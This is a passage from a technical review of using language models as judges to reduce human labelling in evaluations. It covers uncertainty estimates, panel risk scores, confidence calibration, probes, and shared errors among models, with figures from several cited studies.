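The average entropy measures disagreement, and the information term measures ignorance. Suppose we trust the judge's prediction as much as five human labels, and it predicts an even split on two items. One item has no human labels, and the other has ten, split evenly. Both have the same total uncertainty, but one more label is expected to reduce the squared error about seven times as much on the unlabelled item.

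Lail tested the method with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. In the first experiment, the judge read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice, some of them vague or empty, and predicted how 100 rolls of each would turn out. Lail knew the dice's true biases and could therefore check the estimates of ignorance and disagreement. Estimated ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's actual error and 0.08 with the randomness of the die. Estimated disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with the randomness and −0.12 with the error. The judge's stated confidence was no help, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it was so informative that the predictions were almost perfect.

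The second experiment used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 annotators had decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Each pair started with between zero and ten labels, and each selection rule then chose a tenth of the pairs to receive more. Ranking by ignorance reduced the error in the predicted splits by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty, 8.1 for stated confidence and 8.3 for a random choice. However, choosing the pairs with the fewest labels reduced it by 14.3 units, which is statistically indistinguishable from 15.0. The regression assigned nearly every prediction the same trust, equivalent to about five labels, so the ignorance ranking mostly followed the label counts and did not identify where the judge's own predictions were poor.

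None of the company's outputs have human labels at the start, so the company would not get this advantage. Lail's analysis shows that ranking items by ignorance or by total uncertainty gives nearly the same order when there is equal evidence about every item.

The company's goal also differs from Lail's, because it wants an unbiased average over all items rather than an accurate prediction for each one. For that average, the remaining variance v includes both reader disagreement and the judge's ignorance, and a label that is a coin toss for either reason adds the same amount. The company should therefore sample by total uncertainty. It could skip disputed outputs only if it trusted the judge's predicted splits enough to use them uncorrected. Lail does not test or extend the two-fold bound, and says only that Dorner and colleagues "prove an aggregate limit on judge value".

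### Warning signs from a panel of judges

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to predict when the majority vote of several judges is wrong, without using any human labels. They fitted a model that predicts each judge's probabilities from the other judges' responses, and derived three warning signs from it:

- the panel has no clear preference;
- individual judges are uncertain, or depart from what the other judges' responses imply;
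- the verdict is sensitive to the order of the two responses or the wording of the grading instructions.

They combined these signs into one risk score and compared it with simpler signals. The table shows the error rate for all majority verdicts, then for the half that each signal rated safest.

| Benchmark | All verdicts | Combined score | Token probabilities, averaged over judges | Disagreement among judges |
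|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% | 9.8% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 12.9% |
| LLMEval² (mixed prompts) | 21.0% | 16.0% | 19.0% | 19.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% | 25.2% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 37.1% | 23.8% | 29.0% | 31.1% |

AUROC, a common measure of ranking quality, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Over the five benchmarks, the mean AUROC was 0.70 for the combined score and 0.67 for the averaged token probabilities.

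Even the best result, on MMLU, would save few labels. Suppose a model scores 77% and a judge accepts all its outputs, but the judge's uncertainty splits them into halves with the MMLU error rates, 6.2% and 39.7%. With the best quotas of human labels for these halves, the savings factor is 1.33. Dividing the outputs more finely would raise it somewhat.

The combined score was most useful where the judges agreed. Ba and colleagues compared right and wrong verdicts that had identical votes from the same judges, so that disagreement could not distinguish them. The combined score still had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for averaged token probabilities. In one Chatbot Arena contest, all the judges chose the response the human had rejected. Their verdict was unusually sensitive to the order of the responses, so the combined score marked it as risky.

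### Errors among the most confident verdicts

The AUROC summarises the judge's whole confidence ranking, but the savings factor depends heavily on the errors the judge makes when it is most confident. Average calibration can also mislead. A judge that is right 77% of the time and always reports 77% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help the evaluator choose which outputs humans should label.

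Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, directly measured how accurate judges are when they report high confidence. They gave 14 judges the 350 response pairs of JudgeBench, each with one correct and one subtly wrong response, and asked for a choice and a confidence from 0 to 100. The table covers seven of the judges, and its confidence bands also include any verdicts with a confidence near zero.

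| Judge | Verdicts within 5 points of full confidence | Wrong | Verdicts within 10 points | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 37% | 0% | 69% | 9% |
| Second-best judge | 8% | 12% | 63% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1% | 0% | 38% | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 25% | 14% | 59% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | – | 21% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 48% | 43% | 46% |
| Mistral Nemo | 13% | 64% | 89% | 80% |

The top two judges are DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, but the paper's tables differ on which was best. The best judge comes closest to the purity that a weak judge needs. If it accepted every output of a model that scores 77%, and its confidence separated right outputs from wrong ones as well as it did on JudgeBench, the savings factor would be 2.2 with ideal quotas for three confidence bands. But 131 verdicts without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to 2.3%. At a rate of 2%, the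 factor would fall to 1.6.

**Repeated sampling.** Tian and colleagues also asked each judge every question ten times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. GPT-4o was right on half of the pairs, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by 47 points on average. This implies that about 97% of its answers matched, although half of its verdicts were wrong. Ding found a similar pattern on GPQA. DeepSeek-R1 did better, as repeated sampling raised its accuracy from 77% to 85% and reduced the average gap between its confidence and accuracy from 12 points to 7.

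Studies disagree about how useful **token probabilities** are. They ranked errors fairly well in the panels of Ba and colleagues, but *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.64 for seven judges on JudgeBench, with most near 0.5. This is probably because these judges reasoned at length before giving a verdict. By then the reasoning has settled the verdict, so its probability is high whether or not the reasoning was sound. Ba and colleagues' judges, by contrast, answered with a single letter and no reasoning on LLMBar and LLMEval².

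A probe is a small model trained to predict from a judge's internal activations whether its verdict is right. Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes on about 23,000 labelled response pairs. On the objective questions in that data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Llama 70B was 2.5 points with a probe, 13 with stated confidence and 21 with repeated sampling. The probes were less impressive at telling right verdicts from wrong ones on JudgeBench, where their AUROCs were 0.52 to 0.71, compared with 0.47 to 0.69 for stated confidence. Verdicts that the probes rated highly confident were right more often than those with high stated confidence, but there were fewer of them. On RewardBench, where the judges made few errors, the probes' confidence was too low, and their calibration gaps were mostly larger than those of stated confidence.

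*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared confidence signals at a fixed limit on the error rate. Its method uses labelled examples to find the confidence thresholds above which it can accept verdicts while keeping the share of errors below that limit. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web and tries again. Qwen3-8B graded its own answers to factual questions, with the limit set at 5%. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, the method could accept no verdicts using token probabilities, 31% using a probe, and 71% using a version of the judge fine-tuned to predict its own errors. But on TriviaQA it could accept 12% using token probabilities and none using the probe or the fine-tuned judge.

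Even where the trained signals worked, a limit of 5% is too loose for a weak judge. Fixed thresholds without such a procedure are riskier. *SCOPE* (2026) reports that simple confidence thresholds let through more errors than intended when judges compare two responses.

### Errors that language models share

A second judge could improve the purity of the confident group if it made different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities without written reasoning. They took each classifier's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human-rated essays, dialogues and answers. They checked how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had rated the same items.

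| Classifier | Repeated by the three judges | Repeated by more expensive models from the same companies | Expected from the three judges if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 94.8% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 79.8% | 47.9% |

For Jev, the excess over independent errors was largest in its most confident group of verdicts, which a sampler would label least. Some of these errors may instead reflect human disagreement. In the sets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed.

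Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a cascade, which accepts a classifier's confident verdicts and sends the rest to one of the three judges. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade beat the best single judge's accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points. An evaluator looking for confident errors may therefore find more of them by changing the order of the responses, as Ba and colleagues did, than by asking another judge the same question.

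Stronger models tend to share more of their errors, but the effect varies in size. In the MMLU comparison by Kim and colleagues, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 13.5 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. In their comparison of 349 open models on a harder set of questions, most with ten options, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7, and a shared architecture added 8. Concurrent work by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

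Rao and Callison-Burch found that the more expensive models repeated slightly fewer of the classifiers' confident errors, which appears to show the opposite. But two of the three expensive models were older than the cheap ones they replaced, so the comparison is a poor test of the effect of model strength. Stronger models also make fewer errors in total, so a judge and a model can give the same wrong answer on a larger share of the items they both get wrong and still leave fewer errors undetected.

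### Judges that are wrong where the model is wrong

These studies compare models with one another, but label savings depend on whether the judge confidently accepts mistakes made by the model it grades. Badshah and colleagues give examples of a judge doing this. Qwen3-8B answered that the flag of Chad is plain green and that Steve Carell voiced a character played by Johnny Depp. Without web search, the larger Qwen3-14B accepted both answers and called Carell's role a "well-documented fact". When Qwen3-8B judged its own PopQA answers without search, only 44% of its verdicts were right, which is worse than chance.

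With search results, that figure rose to 88%. Asking the judge to check its own verdict helped much less. With an error limit of 20% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the method could accept 5% of verdicts without search, 7% after a self-check and 74% with search. The search prompt reached 57% even with no search results in it, so much of the gain came from the change of prompt.

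None of these studies shows that the judge was less accurate than the model it graded. JudgeBench pairs always contain one right and one wrong response, so a judge's accuracy on them can't be compared with a model's score. Lail's experiments had no graded model, and Ba and colleagues compared their judges only with the correct labels.

In the closest case, Badshah and colleagues used four judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters to grade answers from Llama 3.1 70B. At an error limit of 5%, the method could accept 4% to 17% of the verdicts on TriviaQA, depending on the judge, and about 1% or less on the other three datasets, even with web search. A language model decided which answers matched the reference answers, so some apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

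The same judges did much better on answers from a weaker model. On PopQA, with an error limit of 10%, the method could accept 89% of Qwen3-14B's verdicts on answers from Qwen3-8B, but only 4% of its verdicts on answers from Llama 3.1 70B.
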